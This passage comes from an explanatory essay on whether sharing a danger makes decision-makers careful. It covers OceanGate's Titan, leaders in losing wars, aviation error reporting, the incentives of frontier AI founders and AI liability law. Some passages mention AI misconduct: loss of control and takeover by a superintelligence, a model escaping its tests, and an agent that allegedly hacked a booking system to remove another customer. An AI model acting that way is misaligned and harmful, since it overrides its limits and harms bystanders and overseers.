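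*Titan* was unregistered, and no government or classification society (a private organisation that certifies ships) had inspected it. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency in 2018, but the agency did not investigate in time to make a difference.

The checks inside the company were also weak. OceanGate's safety manual called for a director of safety, but investigators couldn't find anyone who had held the post, and several employees assumed that Rush was the safety officer. At board meetings, Rush mostly presented his plans. In early 2023 the latest director of engineering left because he thought the company was compromising safety, and Rush didn't fill the post. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that this removed someone who might have blocked that year's dives, as the first director of engineering had done in 2019.

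It is harder to tell whether Rush underrated the danger or knowingly accepted it. During a dive in July 2021, he resisted dropping a tray of weights to bring *Titan* up because the company had no spare tray, and proposed leaving the vessel on the seabed for up to 24 hours until its emergency weights came loose. This suggests at least an unusual tolerance for risk. Money may also have mattered, since by 2023 OceanGate was asking employees to go without pay for a time.

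The threat of prosecution gave Rush little extra reason for caution. Michigan Public (2025) reports that investigators thought he would probably have faced criminal charges if he had survived. But on dives he piloted, an accident serious enough to bring charges would almost certainly have killed him.

A single disaster can't show how common such overconfidence is, and other submersible pilots have been careful. An explorer who descended 10,908 metres into the Mariana Trench in 2012 told the Coast Guard that he wanted a second vessel, or at least a remotely operated one, on hand for dives where a submersible could become entangled. Commercial submersibles that followed the established rules had a strong safety record, although their pilots faced the same kind of danger as Rush.

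Insurance provides better statistical evidence of selection. In the markets that Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry studied, people without insurance were the most exposed to a loss but often the least careful. Their carelessness came from temperament rather than exposure, and any care that exposure added was too small to make up the difference.

### Leaders who cannot afford to lose

Some people are so exposed that caution no longer helps them. Struggling banks sometimes take big risks in the hope of recovering, and a political leader who is losing a war may do the same.

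Suppose a leader can accept a modest defeat now or fight on, with a 20% chance of victory and an 80% chance of a much heavier defeat. The leader values staying in power at 100, losing office but living freely at 40, and prison or death at 0. Heavy defeat would mean prison or death. The choice then depends on what would happen after a modest defeat:

| Fate after a modest defeat | Value of settling | Average value of fighting on | Choice |
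|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | 100 | 20 | Settle |
| Loses office, lives freely | 40 | 20 | Settle |
| Prison or death | 0 | 20 | Fight on |

When leaders consider only their own fate, and not the soldiers who would die, those who would lose only office need a chance of victory above 40% to fight on. The threat of prison can't deter leaders who expect it even if they settle, so they will fight on for any chance of victory.

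Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, argues that leaders of mixed regimes, which fall between democracy and dictatorship, are likely to lose power and face exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat. Leaders of democracies and dictatorships have a better chance of avoiding that outcome if they settle. He found that when a mixed regime was losing, wars lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides.

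However, mixed regimes differ from others in more than the fate of their leaders. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans describes them as made up of several competing groups that shut much of the population out of power. These groups might struggle to agree on peace terms even if none of their leaders feared prison.

Prorok's (2013) comparison depends less on the type of regime. In civil wars between 1980 and 2010, leaders held responsible for the war were less likely to end it or make concessions than leaders who could more easily avoid the blame. This fits the idea of a desperate bet, because a leader who inherits a war can blame a predecessor for losing it. But leaders who start a war may also believe in it more strongly, which would make them slower to give up regardless of the punishment they expected.

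Leaders may also have ways to escape punishment without fighting on. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when the losing side replaced its foreign minister. They suggest that a leader can blame the departing minister and then concede, but they did not test whether the leader avoided punishment. A leader who has already decided to make peace might also appoint a new minister to negotiate it, in which case the replacement would be a result of that decision.

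*Logics of War* (Weisiger, 2013) attributes the worst wars mainly to countries that can't trust an opponent to keep a peace agreement, often because they fear that it is growing stronger. These wars, the 10% that were both long and intense, caused 86% of battle deaths over the past two centuries. He argues that leaders can start a war for their own benefit, but as losses mount, the public learns that the war isn't in its interest and may disobey or replace them. Such wars can therefore be long or intense, but not both. If he is right, leaders' personal fears prolong some wars but don't explain most of the killing.

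Goemans's theory implies, uncomfortably, that a safe retirement for a losing leader could save lives. In the example, an offer of comfortable exile worth 40 would persuade the third leader to settle. Debs and Goemans support this in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* with a formal model and data on different kinds of regime. In their model, leaders concede more readily when losing office has milder consequences. But the same offer would make starting a war less dangerous for the next leader.

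### Mistakes that nobody reports

A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude and meets no other aircraft can usually keep quiet about it. Reporting the mistake might prevent someone else's accident, but it could also get the pilot suspended. As with injuries in Korean workplaces, harsher penalties give people more reason to stay silent. Safety staff then lose chances to learn from near-misses, which offer more lessons than accidents because they are far more common.

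In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into Mount Weather on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) traces the American reporting scheme to this crash. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a crew from another airline had earlier narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody told other airlines because there was no way to share the warning. Fear of punishment wasn't obviously to blame, since the first crew's employer did find out about the near miss.

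The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, deals with both problems. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for it, but NASA runs it and keeps the reports confidential, so pilots don't have to confess to the body that can punish them. The regulator also offers limited protection. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the case meets conditions listed by Boldmethod, a website for pilots:

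- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The pilot filed a report within ten days.
- The pilot has not used the protection in the past five years.

These limits address much of the worry that forgiveness encourages carelessness. A pilot can't claim the protection for a deliberate violation or rely on it every few months. Australia has a similar scheme. Pilots who report their own violations within ten days can avoid paying a penalty, according to the ATSB's *Aviation Self Reporting Scheme*.

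Pilots and other aviation staff have filed more than 1.3 million reports with the American system since 1976 (NASA, 2017). General Aviation News (2012) put the yearly total at about 60,000 and quoted an official who said that most reports did not involve a violation. People who had not committed a violation had no penalty to escape, so the waiver can't explain all of the reports. Confidentiality may matter as much, because a pilot can fear an employer or colleagues as well as the regulator.

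A Danish reform suggests how many mistakes can go unreported. In 2001 Denmark promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported their errors. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Controllers can't have started making 60 times as many errors, so most of these incidents would presumably have gone unreported under the old rules. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so the promise of immunity doesn't explain the whole increase.

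More reports don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. Voss, a safety expert quoted by InvestigateWest, calls the NASA system "the backbone of our system now" and partly credits it for making flying safer. His judgement is informed, but the American system covered the whole country from the start, so there is no similar group of pilots without it to compare. In the mid-1970s, airlines also began to install devices that warn pilots of approaching ground, which would have reduced crashes like that of Flight 514 anyway. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* adds that many reports only remind operators of hazards they already know about, and that the money might do more good elsewhere.

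Mistakes may also be unusually easy to forgive in aviation. The reporting system removes some of a pilot's legal risk, but the pilot still has to fly the plane and could be hurt in a crash. A manager in a distant office who was given a similar amnesty might have little reason left to be careful. The aviation rules partly allow for this by excluding accidents, so a person who causes serious harm can still be punished.

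OceanGate discouraged reporting more crudely, by firing people who raised concerns. In July 2022 *Titan* got caught in the wreck of the *Titanic*, but nobody filed the incident report that the company's manual required. The U.S. Coast Guard found mentions of only 12 incident reports in the maintenance records, and OceanGate could not produce any of them.

### When exposure should work

A small extension of the model of care shows when exposure ought to make people careful. A precaution is worth taking, for a person who thinks only of their own loss, if it costs less than

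*d · L · (p₀ − p₁)*

Here *L* is the extra loss the person would suffer if the harm occurred, *p₀* and *p₁* are the person's estimates of the chance of harm without and with the precaution, and *d* is the weight the person gives to a delayed loss, which is 1 if the loss would be immediate.

People who share a danger will guard against it only if they can see it. Otherwise they will think the chance of harm is already low without any precaution. They also need some control over the danger, or a precaution will hardly change that chance. The loss has to come soon enough to matter to them, and they must still have something to lose.

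Suppose a precaution costs £20,000 and cuts the chance of losing £1 million from 10% to 4%. It is worth £60,000 to someone who meets all four conditions, but much less if any one of them fails:

| Situation | Value of the precaution |
|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | £60,000 |
| The person sees only a tenth of the danger | £6,000 |
| Others ignore instructions, so the chance falls only to 9% | £10,000 |
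| The loss comes in ten years, and the person discounts it by 15% a year | £15,000 |
| The person will lose £900,000 of the £1 million anyway | £6,000 |

The person takes the precaution only in the first case. Underestimating the danger and facing a distant loss each make the precaution seem less valuable, and because these effects multiply, both together reduce its value far more than either alone. If the person sees only a tenth of the danger and the loss is ten years away, the precaution is worth only about £1,500 to them.

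A heavier penalty can overcome some of the reasons people ignore a danger they share. Someone who thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size might respond to a penalty ten times as large, provided they could pay it. But a penalty of any size will have little effect on someone who thinks the chance of harm is zero, or on a leader who expects prison after any defeat.

The Dutch bankers' personal guarantees nearly met all four conditions. The bankers chose which issues to back, knew the companies, and lost money as soon as an issue failed to sell.

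Rush controlled *Titan*, a failure would kill him at once, and he had his life to lose. Yet he apparently didn't see the danger, although he had the means to look for it. After a dive in July 2022 on which customers heard a bang, sensors recorded a change in the strain on the hull. The NTSB found that OceanGate's analysis of its sensor data was flawed. According to The Jerusalem Post, Rush had set all the warning thresholds himself and opposed fitting an audible alarm.

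## How exposed are the people who run frontier AI companies?

The people who run frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, may share a danger with everyone alive, whereas Stockton Rush shared the danger of *Titan* with four other people. Some researchers fear that these companies will build a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, and lose control of it. In the worst case, it would kill everyone, including the people who built it.

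That possibility supports the hopeful argument that AI leaders will slow down or stop voluntarily if the danger becomes serious, because they want to live. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, applied similar reasoning to humanity as a whole in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He thought the risk was fairly high but expected people to unite against it as it grew. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offers a version for a single company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

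In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect self-preservation to stop the companies in time. They think a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They compare the companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one before, but the top rung will explode and kill everyone, and nobody knows which one it is. Someone who badly wants to live might still take the next step, since every rung so far has been safe. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that many people have been willing to risk their lives for power, glory, a cause or a scientific discovery.

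### When a founder accepts a chance of death

Suppose a founder would gain *G* if the technology works, and places a value *V* on their own life. A founder who thinks only of themselves goes ahead if the chance of death, *p*, satisfies

*p · V < G*

If the founder's gain is worth 5% of the value of the founder's life, the founder would accept a risk of death of up to about 5%. Most people would gain much less. If they gained 0.5%, they would accept a risk of only about 0.5%. (The exact limits are slightly lower, because nobody collects the gain if they die.) At a risk of 2%, the founder would go ahead and the public would want the founder to stop, even though a catastrophe would kill them all.

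The public doesn't get to choose whether to take the risk. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, writes in *Full speed ahead* that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone else over whether Häggström will live to 65.

Money alone may not make *G* very large for someone who is already rich. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In the 2023 working paper, Jones considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a one-in-three total risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, society should stop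 after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't use the AI in either case.

The more cautious version of this model limits how good consumption can make life. For an average American, even unlimited consumption would justify at most a 14% chance of death. The same formula gives a limit of 1.4% for someone who already consumes ten times the average, and 0.14% for someone who consumes a hundred times the average. On these assumptions, a desire for more money can't explain why a billionaire would accept a 10% chance of dying. It could explain this under the model's other assumption, that each doubling of consumption is worth the same. A founder may also want power or a place in history.

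A founder who owns a small part of a large company also bears little of the cost of some precautions. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on safety tests that cut everyone's chance of death by 1 percentage point. A founder with 1.4% of the shares bears $14 million of the cost but gets the whole reduction in their own risk. That is worthwhile for any founder who values their life at more than $1.4 billion, as someone with a $20 billion fortune probably does. Founders who share the danger should therefore be willing to pay for precautions, provided that they believe the danger is real and the precautions don't let a rival overtake them.

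### Rivals

A founder who expects other companies to build superintelligence anyway faces a different sum. Holding back removes only part of the danger, so the founder compares the chance of death if their company builds with the chance if it doesn't. In this example the first is always 5%:

| What the founder expects if their company holds back | Chance of death after holding back | Gain needed to go ahead |
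|---|---|---|
| Nobody else builds it | 0% | 5% of the value of life |
| Rivals probably build it, with similar care | 4% | 1% |
| Rivals build it with less care | 8% | None |

In the last case, even a founder who cared only about staying alive would go ahead. The user RogerDearnaley makes this argument on Anthropic's behalf in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In his example, the chance that things go well is about 80% if Anthropic leads and 60% if another company does. By stopping alone, Anthropic would double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%.

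But every company can say the same about its rivals. At most one of them can be the safest, and founders are poor judges of which one.

Competition can also make a company less careful, because safety work takes time and a company that spends more time on it may fall behind. Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which one company's risk-taking pushes its competitors to take more risk or drop out, which puts more pressure on the first company. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, and finds that a greater risk of catastrophe does not halt the race. If a company would suffer the catastrophe whether it won or lost, the danger gives it little reason to prefer losing.

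Amodei thinks competition can drive a race to the bottom but can also make companies safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and the pressure can only work on practices that recruits or customers can see.

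Many employees at frontier AI companies evidently feel pressure not to slow down. In July 2026, staff published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow down together.

A selfish founder who fears superintelligence should favour a limit that slows every company equally, because the founder would become safer without losing ground to a rival. The shared danger may therefore make leaders support a common limit even when it doesn't make them stop on their own. But the company in front might also favour a limit to preserve its lead.

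### The prospect of a much longer life

A founder might gain extra years of life as well as money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, would lengthen the average life if

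*(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Jones also treats longer life as an exception to his results favoring caution. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's happiness, but an extra decade of healthy life may be worth almost as much to them as the decade before.

The 97% limit depends heavily on its assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If a person discounted future years by 3% a year, one of the rates Bostrom uses, the limit would be about 44% even with a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

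More importantly, the 97% comes from a choice between launching now and never launching, but companies can also wait and make the technology safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today, and a founder has a 0.3% chance of dying from something else in the next year. That is roughly the figure for Americans in their early forties, the age of the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. Waiting a year lowers the founder's chance of reaching the long life by 0.3% of 80%, or about 0.24 percentage points. The wait is worthwhile for the founder if a year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than that. An 80-year-old has about a 5% chance of dying within a year, and would need the risk to fall by about 4 points.

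Bostrom likewise finds that people who are old, ill or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, as most AI founders are. In his more detailed models, the best strategy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. So even a founder who wanted above all to live for centuries would have a reason to wait, as long as no rival went first.

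These calculations leave out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. For this reason, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he would not, all things considered, endorse looking only at people alive today.

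AI leaders know about this argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised Bostrom's paper in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he had himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Hope for medical progress is clearly part of his stated motive for building AI, and he says he feels the urgency "personally". But he doesn't say he would take a large risk for the sake of his own health, and in the same essay he calls for AI companies to slow down.

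### Harms that founders would not share

Shared danger can make founders careful only about disasters that would reach them. Amodei also worries about criminals who use AI for cyberattacks, and about severe economic disruption. The founder of an AI company is very unlikely to be a patient in a hospital that hackers shut down, or a user hurt by a chatbot's dangerous advice.

Such harms affect a founder mainly through the company, if it loses customers or lawsuits. If the company has to pay $1 billion, a founder who owns 1.4% of the shares loses $14 million, which is 0.07% of a $20 billion fortune. In the model of care, a decision-maker who bore 5% of the loss spent nothing on precautions, and this founder bears less than a third of that share. The founder may still want to prevent the harm out of conscience or to protect the company's reputation.

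A pandemic started with the help of AI would fall somewhere in between. It could kill a founder, but rich people can more easily isolate themselves and get good treatment.

A founder who is sincerely afraid of extinction may therefore take little trouble over ordinary harms. A company may also handle ordinary harms well and neglect the risk of extinction. If its chatbot misbehaves today, customers complain, and the company will fix it to keep them, but no customers would be alive to complain after an extinction. Evidence that a company handles one kind of danger well is a poor guide to how it handles the other.

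### Shares, votes and pledges

Anthropic had to disclose its leaders' financial stakes when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports from the filing that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, and that together they own about 10%. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the shares sold for $83 each on 18 November, which made each founder's holding worth about $20 billion.

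On the second day of trading, the share price fell from $97.17 to $88.91, and each founder's holding lost about $2 billion. A safety failure that frightened investors could easily cost the founders as much, so they have money at risk. But they also gain from their shares when the company grows quickly, and owning shares did not reliably make bankers careful before 2008.

Bankers had the strongest reason to gamble when their banks were close to failure. Anthropic doesn't seem close to failure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand in October and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If its revenue stopped growing, those commitments could make a desperate gamble more attractive.

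The founders can't sell their shares as freely as the chief executive of Lehman Brothers did. They can sell some after about six months, but may have to wait up to a year from 18 November to sell the rest. Most staff have to wait up to six months. These limits protect new investors from a rush of sales, and they will expire long before anyone knows how most of the risks of AI have turned out.

The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a portion worth about $112 billion at the initial price. That would leave each of them with about $4 billion. In the filing, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders can change their minds. About half of the staff take part in a separate scheme for donating shares, and Anthropic matches their gifts.

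A founder who plans to give away 80% of their fortune has less to gain personally from a higher share price, so personal greed is a less likely motive for moving fast. But the founder may care as much about the charities as about their own spending, and the charities will get more if the company grows, so growth may be just as attractive. Anthropic has also put 5% of the company into a charitable fund, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half.

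The founders' shareholdings also can't show how dangerous they think AI is. A mortgage manager who expected a crash could have protected themselves by selling their house, but selling shares wouldn't protect a founder from extinction. Keeping the shares is therefore not a sign that a founder is confident AI is safe.

Control of Anthropic is separate from ownership. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters but carries no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the directors. In that respect the trustees resemble the adviser on a fixed fee. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

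The founders can therefore slow the company down even if other shareholders object, which also makes it harder for them to blame those shareholders if they don't slow it down. Some other AI companies have similar arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, and SpaceX, which also develops AI, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in the company. OpenAI still grew very quickly under him, so financial reward can't be the only thing that drives AI leaders.

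### What insiders believe

In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Such outcomes could include disasters that most people survive, but 25% is far above the 5% that the selfish founder in the first example would accept.

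Amodei's conduct makes more sense if he expects the danger to come mainly from other companies. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post guesses that Amodei would put the risk below 1% if Anthropic reached superintelligence first. Nobody can verify that guess, but if it is right, he could believe the danger is serious, want to live and still think he should keep building.

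Some people outside the companies are more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano has called for a pause until companies are much better at controlling their models.

Anthropic's filing is less alarming than Amodei's essays. Mowshowitz found that it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, which is a little surprising because companies usually list every danger they can think of in such documents to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. He also concludes that the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei has written that it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human involvement. The plan is compatible with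 that warning if Anthropic keeps people closely involved, but it also gives the company a commercial reason to involve them less.

### What insiders did

Most employees who signed the July statement probably sacrificed little by doing so. They asked for the means to slow development later, and didn't promise to stop working in the meantime. The statement is good evidence that many insiders worry about the pace of development, but weaker evidence of what they would give up to change it.

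Resigning can cost much more. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take them away. Few people would do that unless they believed what they said about the danger of AI. But when the most worried people resign, they can leave the decisions to people who worry less.

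Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who have estimated the effect of Anthropic's latest safety measures. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

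*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's estimates. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | |
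| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | AI research is fully automated about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Wait 60 days (Lifland: 60–90 days) | AI research is fully automated about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

The effects are small partly because a company waiting to use its newest model can continue its research with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is a little too low. The figures for the waiting periods assume that companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress. Both sets of estimates depend on one model of a process nobody has yet observed.

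Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast if both describe Anthropic's own progress, because losing only a few days of progress can't shrink a lead much. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that the pause set Anthropic back even less, because it may have just finished pretraining some models and would then have needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. RogerDearnaley replies, in effect, that the delay is only one of several sacrifices, since the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

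Häggström is less impressed. He had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be offering to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait in the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

Anyone's motives are hard to infer from this record. A founder who mainly feared being killed by a careless rival's AI would keep building, take modest precautions and ask governments to slow everyone down. A founder who mainly wanted to win might do the same, because modest precautions attract staff and customers, and a limit on every company could protect their company's lead. A founder in a hurry to cure diseases might also keep building, but would have less reason to support a long delay. The record is still evidence that AI leaders do not ignore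 the danger completely, and that fear for their own lives is not enough to make them stop.

A company would reveal more by giving up something valuable while it was clearly ahead, when it could not argue that a rival would overtake it. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI came to seem impossible would also be easier to judge if he said in advance what evidence would convince him. Otherwise, he has to decide whether the evidence is bad enough while he has billions of dollars and his life's work at stake.

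## Would liability make AI developers more careful?

Legal liability could give AI companies a reason to be careful whether or not their leaders fear for their own lives. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion and that its insurance did not cover the whole amount. Anthropic could afford the rest, but liability gives a company much less reason to avoid a disaster that would cost more than it owns or leave no court to sue in.

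### How a lawsuit works now

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of liability for injuries that clearly applies to American AI developers. The injured person has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury through that failure.

The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, has sued OpenAI. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into a week to release the model a day before a rival product from Google. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly and that Raine was already mentally ill. A jury may therefore have to decide whether the tests were adequate and, if they weren't, whether better ones would have saved him.

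The second of those is often harder to prove. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that plaintiffs will struggle to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan is less worried, because judges often accept weaker proof of cause when there is strong proof of carelessness. They did so for workers with cancer who couldn't show which company's asbestos had made them ill. A court also doesn't always need to know what happened inside a model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without seeing the data.

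Negligence law also leaves out some kinds of harm. American courts recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so if a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the company.

People can also sue under product liability law, where they have to show that a product was defective but sometimes don't have to prove that anyone was careless. American courts haven't settled whether software is a product or a service. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product and allowed a lawsuit over it to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review that decision. The European Union has a clearer rule. From 9 December 2026, a directive makes it easier to claim compensation for defective software.

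Product liability covers only what a company sells or distributes. If thieves steal a model and use it to harm people, or a model escapes from the company's own tests and attacks someone's computers, the victims have to sue for negligence.

Several companies may stand between the developer and the victim. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. That customer might blame the user, the company that built the agent, the developer of the underlying model or the cloud provider, and each of them can blame the others.

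Contracts complicate this further because they can change who bears the loss. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that almost all modern software comes with terms that disclaim liability. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago. A contract can't stop someone who never signed it from suing the developer, but it can require a small business that uses the model to repay the developer's losses. Other contracts make the developer cover someone else's losses. According to Sellers, Anthropic's filing also discloses promises of this kind, called indemnities, that have no upper limit.

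### Strict liability

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills for state legislatures. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) would settle the dispute about software by classifying frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also cancel contracts that pass a developer's liability to other businesses.

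The other bill, Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), goes further by making developers strictly liable if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

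The bills apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This spares university researchers and start-ups, but a fixed threshold can become outdated as companies learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

Supporters of strict liability argue that it gives AI developers a reason to invent new precautions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that no one knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A company can protect itself under negligence by following established practice, but under strict liability it must pay for any harm that established practice fails to prevent.

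Weil also says that under current law, a court wouldn't count "don't build it" as a reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan disagrees. American courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take, and he expects juries to treat a dangerous AI model similarly. If he is right, the two rules differ less in practice than they seem to.

His main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for harms to strangers but couldn't charge for benefits to them. Suppose a model that finds software flaws would help defenders prevent $10 billion in damage, help criminals cause $2 billion, and earn its developer $1 billion. Releasing it would be worth $9 billion to society as a whole. A strictly liable developer would withhold the model because releasing it would lose the company $1 billion, whereas a court applying a negligence standard could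 find the release reasonable. Weil replies that governments can pay for such benefits directly, through grants or prizes, while still holding developers liable for the harm.

American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI without new legislation. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts won't adopt it if they see AI as socially useful. The existing rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting also generally excludes activities in common use, and more companies learn to build powerful models every year.

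### Harm larger than the company

Under strict liability, a company can't pay for all the harm it causes if the harm exceeds its assets. This is called the judgment-proof problem. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion disaster. It can choose one of three safety programmes or do nothing. The last two columns, calculated from his figures, give the cost of the programme plus the average loss, in millions of dollars.

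| Safety programme | Chance of disaster | Cost to everyone | Cost to the company under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | 2,010 | **60** |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | **400** | 205 |

The company chooses the basic programme, although everyone would be better off with the comprehensive one.

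Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, as Shavell did for judgment-proof companies in general. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company can escape liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the average cost of $60 million it would otherwise face. But if courts insist on the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the company goes back to the basic one, so the stricter standard would make it less careful.

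Richer companies have more to lose. In this example, a company would choose the comprehensive programme under negligence if it had more than $30 billion, and under strict liability if it had more than $37.5 billion. Anthropic's $131 billion is well above both figures, so either rule might give it enough reason to prevent a disaster of this size.

Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent disasters that would do more damage than the company could pay for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. A precaution that cut the chance of a $16 trillion pandemic from 0.1% to 0.05% would be worth $8 billion to society. A company with $131 billion to lose would reduce its own expected losses by only about $65 million.

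### Punishing near misses

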